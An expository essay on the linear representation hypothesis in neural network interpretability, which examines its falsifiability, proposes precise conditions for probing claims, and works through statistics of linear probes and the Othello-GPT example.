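# Making the linear representation hypothesis falsifiable

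## What the hypothesis says and why the usual version cannot be refuted

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how neural networks hold information while they process an input. A language model converts the word "queen", for example, into a long list of numbers. According to the hypothesis, each property of the word, such as being royal or being feminine, corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. Much research on the inner workings of language models starts from this hypothesis. But most statements of it don't specify which properties, model or part of the model they cover, so no experiment can count against them.

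A neural network computes in stages called layers. A typical layer takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The vector that an input produces at a given point in the network is called an activation. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. In a large model the vector has thousands of entries, so each activation is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space.

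A feature here is a property of the input, such as whether a noun is feminine, whether a film review is positive, or which day of the week a sentence mentions. More precisely, it is a function that assigns a value to every input.

### A small example

Suppose a toy network has activations of only two numbers, and gives "man" the activation (1, 1), "woman" (0, 3), "king" (4, 2) and "queen" (3, 4). Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives (−1, 2), and so does subtracting "king" from "queen". Adding (−1, 2) to the masculine word's activation gives the feminine word's activation in both pairs, so (−1, 2) is a gender vector for this network. In real networks the two differences match only approximately. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported regularities of this kind in 2013, in an older type of language model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) says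 this finding probably helped make linear representations prominent.

Most of the evidence comes from three tools, which the toy network can illustrate. The first, a linear probe, is a linear function trained on labelled activations to predict a feature. In the toy network, a probe with weights (−1, 3) and bias −5.5 scores "man" and "king" at −3.5 and "woman" and "queen" at +3.5, so the sign gives the gender. The probe's weights are not the gender vector, which shows that the direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction in which the activations move when the feature changes.

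Steering means adding a vector to an activation while the model runs, to change its output. Adding (−1, 2) to the activation for "king" gives (3, 4), and the later layers then compute exactly as they would for "queen".

The third tool, the sparse autoencoder, needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. For the toy network, a suitable dictionary would contain a "person" direction (1, 1), a "royalty" direction (3, 1) and the gender vector. "Man" uses only the first, and "queen" is the sum of all three. Three directions in a two-dimensional space cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some readings will interfere with others. Researchers call this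 arrangement superposition. High-dimensional spaces have room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles, and the interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

### The formulation of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularized the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space. Each feature fᵢ has a direction Wᵢ, and when several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Only the step from the features to the activation has to be linear, so the features themselves may be highly non-linear functions of the input.

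Elhage and colleagues gave several reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear. A neuron that matches a template outputs a larger number the better the match, which is already a linear representation of the template. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can read it in one step, whereas some other format would take several layers to read. They also suggested that separate directions help a network generalise from less data. These are arguments about efficiency, and they describe their conclusion, that non-linear formats are generally inefficient, as an intuition.

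Two years later Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition combines two claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that their vectors add and a more intense feature has a longer vector. A two-dimensional feature could still satisfy the second claim. The usual candidate is the days of the week, which some studies found arranged in a circle. Olah regards the second claim as the deeper one. He expects most interpretability work to adapt with little change if features have several dimensions, but says it is "back to the drawing board" if they do not add and scale.

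Other authors have kept only one half of the hypothesis. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, state it as the claim that activations are sums of feature vectors. Lee and colleagues take only the 2022 paper's sentence about directions. A researcher who trains a probe tests a different claim, that a linear function can recover the feature's value. This can be true even when the activation as a whole is not a sum of feature vectors. In his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch, who with Kiho Park and others distinguished three notions of linear representation, calls the hypothesis a piece of "widely believed folk wisdom". He set out to learn whether it was true, and quickly turned to asking what it means.

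### All features or some features

The claim that "neural networks represent features as directions" does not specify how many features it covers. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith distinguishes a strong reading, that networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak reading, that they represent some of them this way.

Lee and colleagues follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific hypothesis must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All features are directions" meets this standard because one feature that a network uses and stores in another way would refute it, and the circle of weekdays looks like such a feature. No experiment can refute "Some features are directions." A defender can respond to any non-linear feature, as Lee and colleagues put it, "well, that wasn't one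 of the *some* features!" Even a thousand non-linear features would not refute the claim, because the next feature might be a direction.

The weak version cannot be refuted because it combines the word "some" with an unspecified set of features. If a researcher listed twenty features and claimed that at least one of them was a direction in a given model, showing that none of them was would refute the claim. Nobody who invokes the weak version provides such a list, and the number of possible features is unlimited.

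The weak version is also very easy to confirm, because a single convincing example establishes it for good. Smith considers it well supported and is surely right. But one example doesn't justify assuming that the next feature is also represented linearly, which is what most people want from the hypothesis. Taken literally, the weak version is not a general claim, so when Lee and colleagues object that supporting examples do not make it "generally true", they are really objecting to a generalisation that readers silently add.

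That generalisation is weaker than it looks, and they give two reasons. First, features that share a name may be different features. One study of gender tests whether a vector leads from "king" to "queen", while another looks at gender bias in sentences about a nurse. Second, the objects of study keep changing. Unlike physicists, who study the same universe throughout, interpretability researchers regularly face a new model, trained on other data, that the old experiments did not test.

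The strong version has a reputation for being easy to refute, partly because of a paraphrase. Lee and colleagues quote it with a plain "all", but Smith wrote "all (or the vast majority of)", and his weak version says "some or many". A single counterexample would not refute Smith's strong version. To do that, one would have to know what share of a model's features are directions, which requires knowing how many features there are, and nobody knows that. Olah reports in the same Anthropic update that a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the model also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He guesses from this that the true number of features is at least a hundred times larger. Elhage and colleagues' claim that linearity is "widespread" is hard to refute for the same reason.

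Even the claim that all features are represented linearly has a fixed meaning only if "feature" does. Elhage and colleagues say that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and that even a representation designed to be non-linear can count as linear with "more exotic features". For example, if a model represents weekdays on a circle, the original wording allows a defender of the hypothesis to say that the features are the circle's two coordinates rather than the day, and that each coordinate is a direction.

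They offered three working definitions of a feature, and none closes the gap:

- Any function of the input. This lets in arbitrary mixtures, such as "cat plus car", that nobody expects to have a direction of their own.
- Any property that humans can understand. This shuts out whatever a model may have discovered that we have not.
- Any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This is the definition they had in mind when writing.

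A neuron is a direction, one of the axes of the activation space. Under the third definition, a property that large networks never store along a direction is therefore not a feature, which makes the hypothesis nearly true by definition. Elhage and colleagues concede that the definition is "slightly circular". Smith observes that it makes sense only to someone who already accepts the strong version of the hypothesis.

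Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, define features as units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Under this definition, a critic and a defender of the hypothesis could at least agree on a test before seeing the data. The critic would have to show that the circle does not split into two independent parts, and the defender would have to show that it does.

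Smith thinks the strong version is probably false, mainly because a network can behave in keeping with a fact without any part of the network standing for that fact. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he calls this tacit representation, as opposed to explicit representation. A network that plays chess may represent the rule for knight moves only tacitly, through circuits and heuristics that together produce legal moves. A probe for the rule could then fail because there is no explicit representation to find. A defender of the strong version can again reply that it covers only features the network uses, and that the rule is not one of them.

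### How researchers use the term

This matters mainly because the phrase is now common. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar in December 2025 for papers that use it. They found one each in 1976, 2001 and 2007, all of which used it to mean something else (the 1976 paper was about how people picture numbers along a line). They also found 2 new papers in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025, for a total of 612. They attribute the rise to *Toy Models of Superposition*.

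They also sort a selection of 67 papers by what the authors do with the hypothesis. Seven of the papers appear under two types.

| Use of the hypothesis | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| Theoretical analysis that supports it | 4 |
| Supporting example from an experiment | 11 |
| Counterexample from an experiment | 6 |
| Study of the conditions under which it holds | 1 |
| Statistical test | 2 |
| Critical discussion of its limits | 7 |
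| Assumption from which a theoretical result follows | 5 |
| Assumption that justifies a linear method | 38 |

More than half of the selected papers fall in the last row, citing the hypothesis to explain why they used a linear probe, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder. The selection covers only 67 of more than 600 papers, so this proportion is not an estimate for the whole literature, but within the selection, papers that assume the hypothesis clearly outnumber those that test it.

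Lee and colleagues object to how such citations are used. A paper may justify a probe in the middle layers of one model by citing a theorem about the final layer, or an experiment on an unrelated feature in another model. The hypothesis is vague enough to cover both the probe and the cited result, so the citation appears to support the probe. Lee and colleagues describe such claims with the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase "not even wrong".

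If the claim proved false for the model, layer and feature they study, the five papers that derive theoretical results from it would lose those results there, because a theorem does not apply where its premise fails. The measurements in the 38 would still be correct as observations. For example, if a steering vector changed a model's output, it did so whatever the format of the representation. But the 38 would no longer have their reason for choosing a linear method, or any assurance that a non-linear method would not have done better. Jennifer White and colleagues showed in 2021 that a non-linear method can do better, when a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

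These methods are unlikely to show that the hypothesis is false. A sparse autoencoder returns a list of directions whether or not the network stores its features as directions, and a low score from a linear probe could mean either that the feature is absent or that the network stores it in another format.

### The case for a loose working assumption

Some researchers would reply that this is too much to ask of a young field. Olah argues that definitions should stay open to revision while understanding grows, and he recommends *Proofs and Refutations*, Imre Lakatos's book on how mathematicians use counterexamples to improve their definitions. He adds that imperfect theories can be productive and that it may be a long time before anyone knows the right way to think about representations. Elhage and colleagues likewise warned against settling on a definition of "feature" too early.

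Past research gives this view some support. The idea that features are directions in superposition led researchers to use sparse autoencoders, with which they found many interpretable features. Despite his doubts, Smith calls the success of the search for linear features "quite dramatic" and thinks that sparse autoencoders can be useful even if the strong version is false. Olah revised his account of linearity in response to work on multidimensional features, and he also named the result that would force him to start again.

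Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard. They define mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network by its internal causal workings, as a practice that produces falsifiable explanations. They compare features to subatomic particles, which nobody observes directly and which researchers have to posit and then discover. If that is right, being vague about what a feature is does more harm than being vague about something researchers can observe directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not commit to linear features, however, so their standard applies to each explanation and does not restrict where researchers get their ideas.

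The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of the hypothesis. As advice on where to look first, "try directions" needs no refutation conditions; it is good advice if it keeps leading to discoveries. The lack of refutation conditions becomes a problem when an argument uses the hypothesis as a premise. Smith's example is a proposal to make AI systems safe by listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is harmless. The proposal works only if the list can be complete, which requires something like the strong version to be true, and no number of successful searches for particular features can show that it is. Smith also suspects that people hold the strong version without noticing and would not defend it if it were spelled out.

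A premise has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore propose dropping the word "some" and asserting the hypothesis about one feature at a time, for a specified model, location and distribution of inputs.

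## A version that names the model, location, feature and dataset

Lee and colleagues write their proposal as a formula, Definition 4, which has two clauses because the literature often mixes up two claims. Representation formation is the claim that a linear function can recover the feature from the activation. Representation use is the claim that the model's later computation relies on that representation to produce its output. A linear probe is evidence only for formation, since an activation can contain information that no later layer uses.

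### The definition, symbol by symbol

Take the claim that a language model represents whether a film review is positive. To put it in the required form, a researcher has to supply:

- M, the model, meaning one particular set of trained weights.
- l, the representation location, for example the residual stream after layer 16 at the last token of the review. Lee and colleagues include the token position because recent probes often pool activations from several tokens.
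- D, the evaluation distribution over possible inputs, for example English reviews posted on a certain website in 2025.
- The feature specification, which has four parts: the possible values (positive and negative), a labelling function y that gives every review its correct value, a loss ℓ that penalises wrong predictions, and a tolerance ε, the largest average penalty that still counts as success.

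Write emb(x) for the activation that M computes at l for the input x. The formation clause is then:

There exist a matrix W and a vector b such that E[ℓ(W·emb(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε.

E stands for the average over inputs drawn from D. In words, at least one linear probe has an average penalty within the tolerance.

The use clause applies to a representation that has passed this test. The researcher specifies an intervention, which is a rule for altering the activation, such as adding a steering vector or swapping in part of another input's activation. M uses the representation over D if the altered activation changes the output as a real change in the feature would. For example, pushing the activation from positive to negative sentiment should make the model continue "Overall, the film was" with "dreadful" instead of "wonderful".

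Most probing papers report accuracy, which fits the formation clause directly. The probe computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is 1 minus the accuracy, and a tolerance of 12% means an accuracy of at least 88%. If the feature is a single number, such as a film's release year or the strength of a sparse autoencoder feature, squared error is a natural loss. For release years, a tolerance of 25 allows a typical error of five years. The target can also be a vector. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a linear function of a subject's activation (such as a country's) gives the model's vector for a related object (such as the country's capital).

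AUROC, a common measure, does not fit Definition 4 because the loss there scores one input at a time, while AUROC compares pairs of inputs. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A researcher who wants to state a tolerance in AUROC has to change the formula.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains a sentiment probe and tests it on 500 reviews that she drew at random from D and kept out of training. The probe gets 460 right. Its accuracy is 92% and its error 8%, but its error over the whole of D could be somewhat higher or lower. The standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500), about 1.2 percentage points. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 5.6% to 10.4%. (Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small proportions, gives 5.9% to 10.7%.)

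At a tolerance of 12%, she can accept the formation clause, because the whole interval lies below 12% and the clause needs only one adequate probe. At a tolerance of 5%, the whole interval lies above the limit, so this probe almost certainly fails. The clause may still be true, because another W and b may do better. At a tolerance of 9%, the test is inconclusive, and she would need about 2,800 test reviews to narrow the interval to one percentage point either side of 8%.

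A researcher who chooses the tolerance after seeing the 8% can therefore report whichever result she likes. The interval is also valid only if the reviews are independent. If the 500 reviews are really fifty originals, each in ten near-identical wordings, the correct interval could be about three times as wide.

Lee and colleagues do not test their formula on awkward cases. Unless another source is named, the difficulties and repairs below are inferences from the formula's wording.

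### A constant answer can pass

Suppose that 90% of the reviews in D are negative. A probe with W = 0 and a suitable b outputs "negative" for every review, whatever the activation. It is wrong on 10% of the reviews, which meets a tolerance of 10%. By Definition 4, every location in every network, even an untrained one, would then linearly represent the sentiment of these reviews.

The tolerance therefore has to be lower than the error rate of the best constant answer. *LEACE* (2023), a paper about erasing concepts from activations, calls this baseline the trivially attainable loss, meaning the lowest expected loss of any predictor that ignores its input. Here it is 10%, so a tolerance of 5% would require the probe to make at most half as many errors as the constant answer. A researcher can also weight the two classes equally, which raises the baseline to 50%.

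The researcher has to state the margin by which the probe should beat the best constant, because the claim is informative only if that margin is large enough. *LEACE* proves that no affine probe beats the best constant, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. (A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.) Equal means prevent a probe from beating the constant because, under a convex loss, its average loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation were replaced by the mean of its class. If those means are equal, the probe would then give the same output for every input, so it could do no better than the best constant. In a real network, two averages over thousands of dimensions will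 hardly ever be exactly equal, so under cross-entropy some probe will nearly always beat the constant slightly.

The choice of loss matters as much as the margin. In an invented example, the activation has one dimension, and positive and negative reviews are equally common. Every negative review has activation 0, while 90% of positive reviews have activation 1 and 10% have −9. Both classes have mean 0, so no affine probe achieves lower cross-entropy than a constant prediction. But the rule "positive if the activation exceeds 0.5" classifies 95% of the reviews correctly. These activations therefore pass a 10% tolerance on accuracy but fail any cross-entropy tolerance that requires beating the constant.

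*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that AUROC can be above chance even when the class means are equal (it is 0.9 in the invented example). But a probe trained to the optimum on cross-entropy gives every example in that data the same score, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5. A researcher who trained her probe in this usual way would miss a rule that is right 95% of the time.

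A constant is the weakest possible comparison. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the consensus in the probing literature is that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a declared control, such as a task with random labels.

### Training accuracy proves nothing in high dimensions

The average in the formation clause runs over D, and a probe's accuracy on its own training examples is no substitute. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 explains why, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Take p points in N dimensions, placed so that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^p ways to divide them into two classes. A flat boundary through the origin can separate this many of them:

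C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

The proof adds one point at a time. Each separable division of the first p points remains separable with the new point on at least one side. If some separating boundary passes through the new point, a tiny shift can put the point on either side, so the division counts twice. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so C(p, N−1) divisions count twice. Therefore C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and repeating the step gives the formula.

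When there are no more points than dimensions, the formula gives 2^p, so every division is separable. With twice as many points as dimensions, exactly half of the divisions are separable. Adding a bias term has the same effect as adding one dimension. For example, a line anywhere in the plane can produce 14 of the 16 divisions of a square's four corners. The other two put diagonally opposite corners in the same class.

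Language model activations have so many dimensions that a linear probe can perfectly fit thousands of random labels. With 4,096 dimensions, for example, it can fit 4,000 labels chosen by coin toss, and it has an even chance of fitting about 8,200. A theorem in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) extends this result to partly random labels, which a linear classifier can also fit perfectly, even with somewhat fewer dimensions than examples.

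Separable training sets are common in practice too. *RAPTOR* (2026) checked the training sets of six probing datasets at 28 layers each and found that a linear classifier could reach zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. The labels were real, and the model may well represent many of the features, but a perfect training score could not have shown that it does.

Cover's count also restricts what D can be. Lee and colleagues refer to an evaluation "dataset" in some places and a "distribution" in others. If D is just the dataset, and the dataset has fewer distinct inputs than the activation has dimensions, then practically any feature satisfies the formation clause with zero loss. D therefore has to be a distribution with many more possible inputs than dimensions, and the dataset only a sample from it. For some features, no such distribution exists. For example, the names of the seven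 weekdays, read as single tokens before the first layer, are only seven points, and a linear function can normally sort seven points in thousands of dimensions in any way.

### What would refute "there exists"

A single probe that meets the tolerance on held-out data establishes the formation clause, but a miss does not refute it, because the researcher may have had too little data. In *Before the Choice* (2026), which probed activations of 5,376 dimensions, the score on a control task rose from 0.394 with about 218 training cases to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. Someone who stopped at 218 might have concluded that the information was missing.

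Probes can miss a linear map that is known to exist. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks that pack many features into fewer dimensions. Each network's own decoder is a map that their probe could have learned. Yet in every network trained with one of their losses and above a certain width, the fitted probe did worse than this decoder, even on the validation score they had used to select the probe.

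To refute the clause, a researcher needs evidence about the best possible probe. Training loss can provide this evidence, though it can't confirm the clause. If some W and b satisfy the clause, their average loss on a large random training sample will be close to ε or below it. The lowest achievable training loss can't be higher than theirs, so if it is clearly above ε, no such W and b exist. Apart from sampling error, the best possible loss over D lies between the lowest training loss and the fitted probe's loss on held-out data.

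This works only if the fit is close to optimal. A high training loss shows nothing if the researcher stopped training early or penalised large weights heavily. A near-optimal fit is achievable with cross-entropy. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) points out that training such a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

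It also takes far more examples than dimensions, since otherwise the lowest training loss is near zero whatever the labels are. Textbook formulas for least squares show how many more. Suppose the labels are pure noise, so that the best possible probe leaves 100% of their variance unexplained. If the activations follow a normal distribution with thousands of dimensions, the expected losses are:

| Training examples per dimension | Training loss (% of label variance) | Held-out loss (% of label variance) |
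|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no finite value |
| 2 | 50 | 200 |
| 10 | 90 | 111 |
| 100 | 99 | 101 |

If no linear function predicts the labels, the training loss with two examples per dimension is still only 50%, so a researcher could not rule out a tolerance of 60%. With ten examples per dimension, she could rule out any tolerance clearly below 90%. For activations of 4,096 dimensions, that requires about 41,000 labelled examples, more than most probing datasets contain.

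Claims about accuracy are even harder to refute, because finding the linear rule with the fewest training errors is computationally intractable in general. The rule that minimises cross-entropy may be a different one, as in the invented example with 95% accuracy. Researchers can make their claims easier to refute by stating the tolerance in squared error or cross-entropy.

If error is measured as squared error, the researcher may need fewer labelled examples. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, showed that one can estimate how well the best linear function would do without finding it. If she knows the covariance of the activations, the number of labelled examples she needs grows only with the square root of the dimension. The square root of 4,096 is 64, though constant factors will raise the real number. The method allows any relation between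 activations and labels, but it assumes that extreme values are not too common, which she would have to check. It looks well suited to language models, because she can estimate the covariance from unlabelled activations, which take only computing time to collect, while labels often require human work.

Kong and Valiant also proved that, without assumptions about the covariance or the size of the weights, there is a constant c such that c·d examples in d dimensions are too few to tell perfectly linear labels from pure noise with probability above two thirds. This is because the signal may lie along a direction in which the activations hardly vary. Definition 4 allows this, since W can be arbitrarily large. A stated cap on the size of W would make the clause easier to refute. It would also bring the claim closer to what most people mean by it, because the later layers are unlikely to use a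 signal that only enormous weights can detect.

A true formation clause can also be uninformative, no matter how much data there is. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can read almost any reasonably smooth property of the input from enough random features. In their simulation, a network received a scrambled version of two hidden variables. With about 100 output features, a linear probe recovered the variables almost perfectly, whether the network was trained or had random weights.

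They propose a stricter definition that requires the activation itself to be mostly a linear function of the named features and limits the variance left over. To test this, they predict the activation from the features. At a width of 1,024, the two hidden variables explained 99% of the variance in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without the penalty, and about 20% in the random network. A probe recovered the variables equally well from both trained networks.

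This distinguishes learned structure from mere richness, but it is too strict for a single feature of a language model. If an activation is a sum of thousands of feature vectors, each feature explains only a small fraction of the variance and would fail on its own, even though the sum is perfectly linear. A more modest fix is to require the probe to do better on the trained model than on a copy with random weights, by a margin stated in advance.

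### The use clause has no tolerance

Suppose an intervention changes the output as predicted for 60% of the reviews. Definition 4 doesn't settle whether M uses the representation, because the use clause sets no numerical threshold. The obvious fix is to give it the same parts as the formation clause: an output to measure, an expected change for each input, a loss for missing that change and a second tolerance. The use clause also needs a baseline, such as the effect of a random vector of the same length.

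Lee and colleagues write "iff" in the formation clause but only "if" in the use clause. Taken literally, this means a successful intervention would show that the model uses the representation, but a failed one wouldn't show that it doesn't. Even with "iff" in both clauses, a failure counts only against the intervention the researcher specified.

The choice of probe also matters, because many different W can satisfy the formation clause and interventions along them can have different effects. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared ordinary least-squares probes with ridge probes, which penalise large weights. The unpenalised probes could decode a feature well even when interventions along their directions failed, while the ridge directions were close to those that an algorithm had found by optimising the intervention directly. The paper recommends choosing the penalty that makes the intervention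 work best. That is reasonable if the final test uses inputs that played no part in choosing the penalty, since otherwise the researcher has chosen the direction because it passes the test.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim must also specify which changes of coordinates count as new descriptions of the same representation. They argue that a complete claim needs this choice, the mathematical object that stands for the feature, the procedure that finds that object, and the property the claim asserts of it.

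The formation clause doesn't need this addition. If someone applies an invertible matrix A to every activation, the probe W·A⁻¹ makes the same predictions as W did, so the clause is true in both sets of coordinates or in neither. The usual tests are less robust, because penalising or capping large weights favours different probes in different coordinates. An instruction to add a vector of length 5 is also meaningless until the researcher fixes the scale.

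### What to fix before seeing the data

If a researcher leaves any of these items open, a defender of the claim has a reply to every negative result.

| Item left open | Reply to a negative result | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "Another version represents it" | The exact weights |
| Location | "It is at another layer or token" | One location, or a list to search with a correction for the search |
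| Distribution | "Those inputs were unusual" | How to sample the inputs, including the wording of prompts |
| Values and labels | "The model's concept is slightly different" | The possible values and the labelling rule |
| Loss and tolerance | "The error is small enough" | Both, with the baseline and the margin over it |
| Probe | "A better fit would find it" | Sample size, penalty, and the training loss that would count as a refutation |
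| Intervention | "A different edit would work" | The edit, its size, the output measure and a second tolerance |

The way a researcher encodes a feature's values can by itself change whether the feature passes a test for linear representation. Suppose a network placed the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle. A linear probe with seven classes would identify every day, because each day can have a score that peaks at its own point. If the researcher instead numbered the days from 1 to 7, the best linear function would explain only 66% of the variance in those numbers, with a typical error of 1.2 days.

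Leaving the input distribution unspecified can just as easily protect a positive result. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe told deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart with 100% balanced accuracy at layer 32 of a language model. None of 5,000 random reshufflings of the labels did as well. But the three kinds of problem also came in different formats, and the format explained the entire separation. The formation clause is true over that mixture of inputs, but the result gives no reason to expect it to hold over inputs whose format and type of reasoning vary independently, which a reader would take the claim to cover.

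*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) named the shortage of specific hypotheses, with concrete null and alternative outcomes, as the main obstacle in interpretability research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to psychology, which responded to its replication crisis with preregistration (publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data) and corrections for testing many things at once.

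*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists optional stopping, outcome switching and selective reporting as bad practices that preregistration exposes. In tests of the sentiment probe, these would be adding test reviews until the interval clears the tolerance, replacing accuracy with AUROC after a disappointing result, and reporting only the layer that worked.

A researcher can still explore by trying every layer and several definitions of the feature on one set of inputs, as long as she then fixes her choices and tests them once on a fresh sample. She doesn't need to fix W and b in advance, because the clause leaves them free to be fitted to the training data.

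When thresholds are set early, a poorly chosen tolerance can lead researchers to reject a claim that was nearly right. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which set numerical thresholds before analysing two small transformers, argues that this risk is worth taking. A claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. The paper credits three of its most useful results to such failures.

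The tolerance is the hardest item to choose, and Definition 4 gives no guidance on it. If the probe has a practical use, the tolerance can be based on that use. For example, a company that wants a probe to flag harmful requests can work out how many missed requests would be acceptable. When the aim is to understand the model, any tolerance is partly a convention, and the most a researcher can do is choose it early and report the baseline next to it.

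Definition 4 is also less general. Lee and colleagues accept this, and list as an open problem why a feature is linear in some combinations of model, location and distribution but not in others. A researcher could still make a broader claim by listing twenty features and five models in advance and predicting that at least ninety of the hundred combinations will meet their tolerances.

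## Probing experiments and the definition of the feature

The best-documented case of a probing result that depended on how the feature was defined comes from the board game Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the mover's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times but never leaves the board.

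Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its input is the list of moves so far, each a single token such as "A4", and its task is to predict the next move. It never received the rules or the state of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

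To find out whether the network tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of at least 20.4% at every layer, while non-linear probes, which were small two-layer networks, had an error as low as 1.7%. When Li and colleagues altered the activations so that the non-linear probe reported a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. These results looked like a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis.

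Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were almost perfect on 1,000 held-out games. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer. Where two figures appear, the first is from the 2022 paper and the second from the 2023 one.

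| Network | Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6%, 75.0% |
| Trained | Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.3%, 98.7% |
| Trained | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |
| Random weights | Linear | Black, white, empty | 73.3% |
| Random weights | Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 74.6% |

A separate study of Othello-GPT, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5%.

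Lee and colleagues place the 99% result at the fourth layer of a seven-layer model, but the network has eight layers, and the figure probably belongs to the output of the fifth. Nanda and colleagues number their columns from 0, and the first column gives 90.9% for "mine or yours". That figure can't come from before the first layer, where the activation contains only the latest move. Elsewhere in the paper, a probe placed before the first layer distinguishes empty tiles from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time. The colour results seem to start one step earlier than the "mine or yours" results, since their first linear figure, 62.2%, barely exceeds the 61.8% from guessing each tile's most common state at that stage of a game. The accuracy gap between the two sets of labels is far too large for this misalignment to affect the comparison, but a claim about one particular layer could easily be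 wrong.

### Why colour fails and ownership passes

For an occupied tile, let o be 1 if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then c = o × p.

Suppose the activation contains o along one direction and p along another. A linear probe computes αo + βp + γ and outputs "black" if the result is positive.

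| Turn | Owner of the disc | Colour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | Player to move | Black | α + β + γ |
| White's | Opponent | Black | −α − β + γ |
| White's | Player to move | White | α − β + γ |
| Black's | Opponent | White | −α + β + γ |

The first two scores must be positive and the last two negative, but each pair adds up to 2γ, so γ would have to be both positive and negative. No linear probe can therefore get all four cases right. Colour is the exclusive or (XOR) of ownership and turn, the textbook example of a function that a linear classifier cannot compute.

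A probe could still get three of the four cases right, but ordinary training won't produce that probe if the cases are equally common. Both o and p then average zero among black discs and among white ones, so the two classes have the same mean activation. By the *LEACE* theorem, no affine probe can then achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant answer.

On Black's turn, p is 1 and c equals o, so the ownership direction gives the colour perfectly. On White's turn, c equals −o, so the same direction works with its sign reversed. In the weekend project that led to the 2023 paper, written up as *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda trained one probe on Black's turns and another on White's, both with colour labels. Both probes were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exactly opposite. Under Definition 4, with the model and layer fixed, the claim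 about colour is true if the positions are restricted to Black's turns but false over all positions.

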